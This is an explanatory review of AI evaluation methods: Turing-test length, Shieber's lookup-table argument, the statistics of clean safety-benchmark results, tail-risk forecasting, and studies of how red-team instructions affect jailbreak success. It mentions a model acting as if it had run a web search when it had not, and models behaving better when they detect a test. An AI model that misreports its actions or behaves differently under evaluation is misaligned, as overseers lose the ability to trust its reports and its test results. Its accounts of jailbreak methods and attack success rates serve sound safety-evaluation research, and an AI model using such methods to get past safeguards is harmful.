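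In the 110-turn test, the model wrote both sides of the first 100 turns and then talked to a person for ten more. The volunteers saw only the last ten turns, so they had no more text to judge than in the 10-turn test, and the fall from 38.9 to 13.3 percent must come from changes in what the model wrote. In conversations where the two sides took strict turns, for example, Qwen's messages went from about 4 words longer than the real person's to about 14 words longer. A live partner might have kept the model closer to its role than its own invented dialogue did. The drop between 3 and 10 turns is more relevant to a time limit, because the volunteers had more text to judge at 10 turns than at 3.

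Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, found that the length of a recorded conversation had no significant effect on how accurately listeners told voice systems from people. They recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems and collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 listeners. No system passed. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7 and 31 percent of the time, and real people to be human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. But the recordings covered a narrow range of lengths, from 20 to 60 seconds, and the listeners couldn't ask questions.

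The results are compatible because different flaws gave the machines away. The voice systems had flat rhythm and the wrong emotional tone, which a listener can hear in almost any sentence, so twenty seconds is enough. The chat models of 2024 kept up a person's style at first but lost it later, so a short test would have missed the problem. Other weaknesses may appear only when someone asks the right question, however long the conversation is. The fifteen-minute games in San Diego had about eleven turns per conversation, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would keep up its persona for 110 turns.

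### How long a table of answers could last

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected that a machine could pass the Turing test with no intelligence. He imagined one that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type in an hour, taking into account everything typed before. Its makers might base the replies on what a particular person, Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine only looks up the next line, so it is no more intelligent than the wire that carries a human contestant's answers, yet it would pass any test of up to an hour. Block concluded that behavior alone cannot establish intelligence, and that how the machine produces the behavior also matters.

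Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that such a machine is logically possible but argues that it could not exist in this universe, because its table would be too large for all but the shortest conversations.

The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. English is fairly predictable, so by a standard estimate each character adds only about one bit of information, which doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. The table needs about a thousand entries for ten characters, a million for twenty, and 2ⁿ for *n*.

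Shieber then estimates the most information the universe could hold. Physics suggests that nothing can store a bit in a space less than about 10⁻³⁵ meters across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic meter. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic meters. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous.

A table with 10²⁰⁰ entries runs out when 2ⁿ reaches 10²⁰⁰, which happens at about 670 characters by Shieber's rounding, or 140 words. At a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute, this takes less than a minute to say. The result barely depends on the physical limit on storage. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more, the table would still last for only about 4,000 characters, or 800 words, which take four minutes to say.

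People type more slowly than they speak, and the table has to branch only on what the interrogator types, because it already contains the machine's replies. In the five-minute San Diego games, an interrogator who sent the typical four messages would need to average nearly 170 characters per message to reach 670. Many probably wrote less. With the eleven messages typical of a fifteen-minute conversation, the average would need to be only about 60. So for typed tests, extending the time from five minutes to fifteen may matter to this argument, even though it made little difference to the verdicts.

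A machine with an incomplete table could still pass one test if the interrogator happened to ask only what it had stored. Shieber addresses this by borrowing from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. For example, someone might claim that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. A skeptic secretly picks one network, scrambles its labels and asks the claimant which one it was. The claimant can work out the answer if the structures differ but can only guess if they are identical, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

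An interrogator can sample a machine's conversations in the same way. Shieber supposes that a machine has a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The interrogator tries *k* conversations at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly in more than three quarters of them. A machine without the general ability passes with probability less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

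Block's machine would still need too large a table if it stored only half of the possible conversations, because each additional character doubles the number of entries. A table that covers half of all 670-character conversations is as large as a complete table for 669-character conversations. If a machine passes enough sufficiently long tests, we can therefore conclude, with a tiny probability of error, that it is doing something other than looking up stored answers.

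The calculation assumes that the interrogator may ask anything and picks questions at random. Shieber warns that a demonstration proves nothing if the questioner keeps to topics that the machine handles well, even though the transcript may look just as impressive. Human interrogators don't pick at random. They open most games with small talk, which is a small and predictable part of the possible conversations, so a table could cover it for longer.

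The argument is hardly necessary for today's models. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, or about 6.5 trillion bits if each number takes up 16. A table of Block's kind with that much storage would run out of space after about 43 characters of conversation, so LLaMa has not memorized all possible conversations.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is intelligent. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's objection and that another objection might succeed. His conclusion also assumes that anything able to converse sensibly without an enormous table is intelligent, which his calculations don't support. A small machine can still rely on shortcuts. ELIZA runs on a short list of rules, and interrogators in the five-minute games took it for the human 23 percent of the time. Some chose it because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

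The modern models' success also depended partly on their manner. GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games with one set of instructions and 73 percent with another, though its underlying abilities were the same. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing a contestant's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Jones and Bergen grant that superficial tricks may have helped, but argue that tricks alone cannot be enough, since a model has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with. ELIZA's low score supports this argument. They conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is only part of this.

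General intelligence would include abilities that hardly any of these interrogators tried to test. Asking a model about its weekend for five minutes will not show whether it reasons badly about unfamiliar problems, and doing so for fifty minutes probably would not either.

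## What 520 harmless answers prove about a rare harm

The chance that an interrogator overlooks a machine's weakness is hard to calculate because it depends on what the interrogator thinks to ask. The calculation is simple for a fixed list of prompts such as AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark of 520 harmful requests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers sent the model each request word for word, without trying to get around its safeguards, and counted how often it complied.

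If a model answers all 520 requests harmlessly, that is good evidence that it complies with fewer than about one such request in 174, but very weak evidence against a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

### The chance of missing a harm

If a model answers each request harmfully with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it answers all *n* requests harmlessly and the test misses the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a test of 520 requests and a model that answers one request in 1,000 harmfully, the chance is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59 percent. At a rate of one in 100, it is only 0.5 percent.

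Evaluators don't know *p*, so they use the formula to find which rates would make a clean result unlikely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5 percent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, this is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58 percent and the exact formula gives 0.57 percent, or one in 174. The exact figure is a 95 percent upper bound, which means that if the true rate were any higher, the test would find at least one harmful answer more than 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being lower, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

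Doctors face the same problem when a treatment causes no complications in a small study. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic warning that zero observed events don't imply zero risk. Tightening the bound takes many more trials. According to *R-BED* (2026), evaluators need 29 trials without harm to put the rate below 10 percent, 299 to put it below 1 percent and 2,995 to put it below 0.1 percent.

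If people send the model a million requests like those in AdvBench, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers at a rate of one in 1,000, and about 5,700 at the upper bound. The clean test is compatible with either number. Even a rate of one in a million would produce one harmful answer on average, and a test of 520 prompts would find no harmful answers 99.95 percent of the time.

Most real requests are harmless, so the rate across all use is lower. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a sample of ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. Automated graders flagged GPT-5.4's answers for extremism about 46 times per million, for violent wrongdoing 159 times and for sexual content 1,102 times.

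### How far a clean result should move an evaluator

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs. She compares two hypotheses, a risky model with harm rate *p* and a safer one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the risky model's probability of giving a clean result divided by the safer model's. Multiplying the evaluator's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds that the model is the risky one. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77, so an evaluator who began with even odds would still give the risky hypothesis a 44 percent chance.

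The table shows how quickly the number of prompts needed grows as the harm becomes rarer. The last two columns give Kaur's calculations of how many clean prompts would halve the odds of the risky hypothesis and how many would cut them to a tenth.

| Harm rate of the risky model | Chance that 520 prompts miss it | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
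| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

AdvBench is therefore large enough to cut the odds tenfold for a harm that occurs at a rate of one in 100, but no benchmark within budget would be large enough to do so for much rarer harms. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the most that one result can shift the odds within a given budget. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the harm is rarer than about one in 72,000. She argues that evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim to know which harms are that rare, and nobody has measured the rates well for help with chemical or biological weapons, for instance.

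The exact boundary depends partly on how much evidence is demanded. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than a needless delay, should want those odds cut a hundredfold. This takes 915 prompts at a rate of one in 100, and 92,097 at one in 10,000. The boundary also depends on which hypotheses are compared. Kaur compares a model with one that is half as risky, which takes about twice as many prompts as comparing it with one that never does harm. Testing can also go beyond 100,000 prompts. Williams and colleagues used automated graders to analyze about 1.3 million conversations. A million independent trials would lower Kaur's boundary to about one in 720,000, which is still too high for a harm that would be catastrophic if it happened once.

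Kaur also calculates how common a harm must be for a clean result to outweigh a single failure. If the risky model's rate is 0.2 percent and the safer one's is 0.1 percent, then in 520 prompts the risky model produces about one harmful answer on average and the safer one about half as many. Exactly one harmful answer is therefore fairly typical of both, and it raises the odds that the tested model is the risky one by a factor of only 1.2. A clean result lowers those odds by a factor of 1.7. If the safer model's rate stays at half the risky model's, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the risky model's rate is about 0.13 percent. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence.

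She calculates that, at a rate of 1 percent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer, but both results favor the safer hypothesis. The risky model should have failed about five times and the safer one two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected under either hypothesis. This comparison concerns only how often harm occurs, not whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all.

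### Better attacks instead of more prompts

The harm rate in these formulas depends on the model, how the evaluator asks, and what the scorer counts as harm. Kaur's calculation therefore works for any attack method if the evaluator knows how often it succeeds on unsafe models (*q*₁) and on acceptably safe ones (*q*₀). A failed attack provides log₂[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)] bits of evidence for safety, where one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

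In her example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. A benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide as much evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.0005 rather than 0.001. A second campaign also succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models, but it succeeds against 85 percent of safe ones. Five failures of this campaign provide only 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the first. The attack success rate that red teams commonly report would not show this difference in evidence.

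The percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate *q*₁, evaluators need a reference model they know to be unsafe, and the estimate will be too high if the new model behaves better because it detects the test. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model they already know to be acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on *q*₀, they can still calculate the minimum amount of evidence a failed attack provides.

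Evaluators can also mistakenly count each message in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and uses nothing from the first.

### Related prompts and single answers

Readers could make a similar mistake with AdvBench, because its 520 prompts are not fully independent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used a subset of 50 because the full set contains many duplicate behaviors. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse a paraphrase, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

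Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a group of related prompts and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they count as about 153, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula gives only an approximation. The correlation in AdvBench could be higher or lower than 0.1.

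A clean result also doesn't show that the model would refuse the same 520 requests a second time. Language models normally choose words partly at random, so a request can have a small chance of getting a harmful answer each time someone sends it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers let it choose partly at random and drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

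Some of those may be false alarms. If an automated scorer wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of the requests would get at least one false flag. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9 percent with the same scorer, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's result.

Reporting how many prompts produced a bad answer, but not how many answers were bad, can leave the rate of bad answers unclear. In 2023 Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such prompts. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so this interval doesn't measure how often a user would receive a bad answer.

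### Prompts that differ from real use

The upper bound applies only to requests like those in the test. If a model's harmful answers come almost entirely from requests of a kind the benchmark leaves out, a clean result puts no upper bound on how often those answers occur. AdvBench, for example, leaves out disguised requests, such as those rewritten in the past tense.

Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar benchmark, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since few ordinary users ask for help with crimes. A fairer comparison would use requests from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

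OpenAI's data show how a null result can mislead. The company tests new models on challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, produced no unsafe answers to the extremism prompts. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of extremist content in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 answers to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The first rate is based on very few cases, but the test showed no change across the four models.

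Williams and colleagues tried a more representative test. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. For types of prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the challenging prompts. It predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

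Even a representative sample of prompts can miss a rare failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Noticing a new kind of failure takes even more data than the rule of three suggests. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of real use for unfamiliar misbehavior, they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times. They could therefore rule out only new types that occur more often than about once in 35,000 samples. The rule of three would have put that limit at once in 233,000.

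### Errors by the scorer

A test can also find no harmful answers because the scorer missed them. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the upper bound by the share of harmful answers that the scorer catches. If the scorer catches half, the bound for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.15 percent.

The correction would be tiny for one automated scorer. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech and other audio, compared the scorer with human reviewers on 500 replies. The scorer missed 3 of the 186 replies the humans considered harmful and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 they considered harmless.

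Automated scorers do much worse on the distorted text that some attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of them against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance. Another scorer had already flagged all the labeled answers as harmful, but the human reviewers agreed in only 1,437 cases. Because the researchers left out answers that scorer had rated safe, their data are much better evidence of false alarms than of misses. False alarms make a model look worse than it is, so they cannot explain why a test found no harmful answers.

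Broadening the definition of harm can make a small benchmark more useful. Kaur points out that a stricter scorer, which also counts borderline answers, raises the measured rate of harm. A model that almost never gives complete instructions may give partial help often enough for a test of 520 prompts to reveal it.

### Forecasting harms that the test did not find

A scorer usually records each answer only as harmful or harmless, which discards information about how likely a harmful answer was. Two requests may both get a refusal even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened.

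The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each test request and measures how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

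The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, predicts such a line for many kinds of data, but not all.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve,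 was too low in 72 percent.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it from the model's own word probabilities takes little computation. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether any request would produce harmful instructions more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases in that test. These forecasts all assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test, so they don't account for attackers who adapt.

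Estimating a tiny probability by ordinary sampling takes a very large number of answers. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's internals.

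In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) can estimate the small probability of a behavior from the model's answers alone, using as few as 200 of them. They search in stages for prompts that cause worse and worse behavior, and track how rare each stage is. But they generate the prompts from random numbers, so the result is not an estimate of how often the behavior would occur in real use. They have tried the method only on overlong and repetitive answers.

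Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, with less encouraging results. They applied it to real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the number of prompts where each model's forecast did worst, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test was hard, since each forecast used only 44 prompts, and it covered a single behavior. Still, underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is.

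One explanation is that a small test may contain no example of the most dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment around this possibility. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. By the miss formula, a set of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of including none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has only a 6 percent chance. If a model's reactions to ordinary prompts are little help in predicting its reactions to the strong attacks, no method of extending the line can make up for a test that has none.

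Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts left the models replying mostly in asterisks. A gentler version left one small model answering normally and cut the squared error of the forecasts to about a third. They warn that this training may lower a model's risk score without making it safer, for example by moving the offensive word to later in the reply, so evaluators should also check the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

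## How written instructions steer a red team

A red team can find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts leaves out, but it usually starts from written instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that an automated attacker succeeded in 22 percent of its attacks when its instructions included examples and in 14 percent when they didn't. They compare this to the framing effect in psychology, in which people respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes. Their experiment is good evidence that instructions affect what a red team finds, but much weaker evidence about which features of the instructions are responsible.

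### What the instructions contain

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human red-teamers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways. Four concern the text: its length, how narrowly it specifies a subject, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. Three concern the red-teamers: their expertise, their incentives and their role, since some only attack while others also judge the answers. The other six are the system under attack, the permitted actions, the format of the findings, the scoring method, whether everyone works at the same time, and the limits on time and queries.

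Red-team instructions vary widely in scope, length and restrictions. Anthropic told its crowdworkers in 2022 to "make the AI behave badly", while other organizers name a single field and list the harms within it. Instructions range from one line to more than 500 words. People usually get a list of things they must not do, while automated attackers are often told that no ethical rules apply to them.

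Time limits range from thirty minutes, for Anthropic's crowdworkers, to two weeks. Meta capped each message at 30 words. In one contest, an attack that took too many turns scored nothing. PAIR, an automated method that revises a prompt after each reply, stops after 20 queries, while some other programs continue until they succeed or stop improving. The number of testers and the amount of work each one does also vary. Seven experts spent a total of 144 hours on the tests in *Render Before Reading* (2026), at a cost of about $20,000. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers each attempted ten tasks.

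Limits in a red team's instructions can make it more likely to find some weaknesses than others. A penalty for extra turns discourages testers from looking for weaknesses that appear late in a conversation, and a 30-word cap rules out long prompts.

Many published reports omit the instructions. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that developers often publish only brief summaries of their red-teaming, with little detail about the method. Readers then can't tell whether the team looked for a harm and didn't find it, or never looked for it.

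### Forty-five versions of the same task

Feffer and colleagues used instructions from five real exercises as templates. The exercises were by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each template for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body or property, and to mental health) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions.

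The same model then wrote 100 prompts from each set, and PAIR refined them against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attacker, the method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

Copyright, the mildest of the harms, shows how the instructions differ in detail. The broadest instructions name only "autonomy harm", which covers any loss of people's ability or right to make decisions and control their identity or output. The middle level names one part of this, misuse of intellectual property. The most specific level adds the example of getting the model to generate a long passage from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

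The attacker's first drafts changed with the version of Anthropic's template it was given. With the broad version, it asked a model to write a customer-service reply and then refuse to let the user edit it. With the middle version, it asked for a story that copied a famous novel's plot under different names. With the specific version, it asked for a chapter of *The Lord of the Rings* in Tolkien's style. A team with the broad instructions might find that a model bullies its users but never check whether it reproduces novels. A red team's instructions can narrow its search just by suggesting where to look, without restricting topics by rule as the Loebner Prize committee did for its judges.

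The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Middle level of detail | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Specific | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Short | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
| Medium length | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Long | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With examples | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
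| Without examples | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| With definitions of harm | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Without definitions | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 | 18.7 |

On average across the three harms, broad and specific instructions did better than those in between, and short and long instructions did better than medium ones. However, specific instructions beat the middle level only for psychological harm. For the other two harms, success fell with each step from broad to specific. The advantage of short instructions over medium ones also comes mostly from psychological harm.

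Feffer and colleagues estimate that switching the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for switching the target model. Both figures are rough because there were only three harms and five targets. The features of the instructions explained about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes, and adding the target, harm and template raised this to only 10 percent.

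Their significance tests may also give p-values that are too low. The statistical model accounts for differences between templates, harms and targets, but not between the 45 individual sets of instructions, each of which produced about 460 of the attacks. If attacks from the same set had a remaining correlation of just 0.01, the usual correction for related prompts would reduce the 20,812 attacks to the equivalent of about 3,700 independent ones. The effect of length is strong enough to remain significant after this correction, but the effect of definitions (p = 0.042) probably isn't.

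### Why wording might matter

One proposed explanation for the effect of detail is that models are more likely to refuse when a prompt names a notorious danger. The results for physical harm fit this explanation. The attacker's success rate against GLM-5.2, which has strong safeguards, fell from 13.9 percent with broad instructions to about 5 percent with either of the more detailed versions. Its success rate rose from 11.5 to 15.7 percent against Mistral-Small, an easier target overall, as the instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues also suggest that narrow instructions leave an attacker less to explore, but they didn't measure how varied its attacks were.

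The levels of detail differ in subject as well as precision, which makes them harder to interpret. Copyright is only one part of autonomy harm, and the researchers tested only one part of each kind of harm, using one example. A different novel or part of autonomy harm might have given a different curve.

The proposed explanation for the effect of length is that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge, long ones give it material for a plausible request, and medium ones restrict it without helping much. Examples provide a pattern to copy, while a definition sets a boundary that may prompt a refusal. But the target model never receives the instructions, so a definition could make it refuse only by changing the attacker's prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

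The data can't isolate the effects of examples and definitions, because the templates also differ in other ways. Only two of the five templates, Anthropic's and AISI's, contain examples, and only Meta's and AISI's define harm. The two templates with examples are also the two longest. Gray Swan's, which has no examples, was for professionals who break into computer systems, so it may have been poorly suited to attacks on chatbots. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the templates with definitions may have done worse for a reason other than the definitions.

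Some instructions may also have confused the attacker, a fairly small model. When it was supposed to seek copyright violations, its first drafts included requests for the opening of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and the first page of the US Constitution, both in the public domain, and for a coffee-shop logo. PAIR revised these drafts before the final attacks, but a poor starting point could still lower the success rate.

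### Programs in place of people

The attackers were programs, but all five templates came from exercises for people. Feffer and colleagues chose these templates because instructions for automated attackers are so closely tied to the surrounding software that changing one feature at a time is hard. They don't regard their simulation as a substitute for studying human red-teamers, who can ask the organizers for clarification or ignore a bad suggestion.

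The researchers kept the time and query limits constant, so their results don't show whether extra time would make up for poor instructions or whether a team would spend it on more attacks of the same kind.

The success rate is a poor measure of evidence for safety, and it also doesn't capture the range of harms found. A team that exploits one weakness a hundred times can outscore a team that finds ten different ones. Nor does the rate reflect how severe each harm is. When GLM-5.2 filled in a form for a new energy drink with Red Bull's name and logo, and when it gave real instructions for making a poison, the judge counted both as successes. Feffer and colleagues reply that they use the rate only to see where results differ, not as a final judgment on any set of instructions.

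A different judge might have produced different results. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied automated judges from those papers to the same answers. The judges disagreed, sometimes enough to change the conclusion of a model comparison. Some counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, while others required that the answer could plausibly cause harm. Feffer and colleagues argue that using one judge throughout keeps their comparisons consistent, though they accept that another could have given completely different rates. Human judges have a similar problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings of equivalent dangerous prompts differed by as much as 100 points depending on the wording.

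Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unnamed leading proprietary model as the target, to see whether the results held for stronger models. This model resisted more of the attacks. Definitions still had a significant effect, while the effects of detail and examples were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.049). Length, which had the strongest effect in the main experiment, had no detectable effect on this model (p = 0.328).

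The researchers then had a version of the same model rewrite the instructions and carry out the attacks. Success rates rose, and detail and length again had clear effects. The overall tests for examples and definitions were not significant (p = 0.083 and 0.182) until the researchers stopped allowing for differences between templates. They had a reason to do so, since five templates are too few to separate those differences from the effects of features that never vary within a template. But without that allowance, the estimated effects of examples and definitions include the effects of any other differences between the organizations' instructions. The replication strengthens the case that instructions matter, but it gives red teams little reason to add examples or remove definitions.

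### Who is on the team

Human red teams also tend to find what their instructions point to. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Each person received a randomly generated assignment specifying a rule for the model to break, how hard to push the model, a situation such as looking for information, and sometimes a group of people to target.

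The researchers compared a sample of STAR conversations with samples from two exercises with more open-ended instructions, Anthropic's and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention. About 25 percent of the STAR sample fell into a cluster about gender and racial bias, compared with 4 percent of Anthropic's and 1 percent of DEF CON's. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21 percent of Anthropic's sample and 1 percent of STAR's. People given open-ended instructions still clustered around certain topics, so their coverage was no broader. The exercises also used different people and models, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference.

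None of the three red teams' conversations matched the problems that users reported. Advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the real conversations that users had flagged for unwanted behavior, but less than 2 percent of each red team's conversations.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people are better at exposing prejudice against their own group. Members of the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of conversations and outsiders in 29 percent, which was not a significant difference. Group membership mattered more when people judged the answers. Members thought the model had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases and outsiders in 39 percent, with a clear difference for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. A red team may therefore elicit a harm but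 fail to count it if only outsiders score the answers. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) similarly warns that only specialists can accurately judge answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

The KAIST template comes from Kim, Lim and colleagues' *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study in which 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities turned discrimination they had experienced into tests of chatbots. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. Because all the participants belonged to the stereotyped group, the study doesn't show whether outsiders would have found less. Each participant had a scheduled session of two to two and a half hours. The work was stressful and prompted negative thoughts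 about their own group, but it also gave them a greater sense of agency. To protect applicants, the researchers turned away seven who reported possible symptoms of trauma, which may have excluded some of the people with the most relevant experience.

Organizers of an automated red team can vary its make-up by changing the instructions. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) had a model write attacks as a red-teaming expert or as an ordinary user with a particular background. This raised the success rate by up to 144 percent over an existing automated method, and the prompts stayed about as varied. A persona may lead the model to try something new, but it doesn't give the model the experience of the person it imitates.

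## How many attempts and hours a safeguard is tested for

Feffer and colleagues gave every red team the same number of queries, but a safeguard's failure rate also depends on how many attempts or hours an attacker has. When the security company Gray Swan attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, single attempts succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, while an attacker with a hundred attempts succeeded 63 percent of the time.

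### One, ten and a hundred attempts

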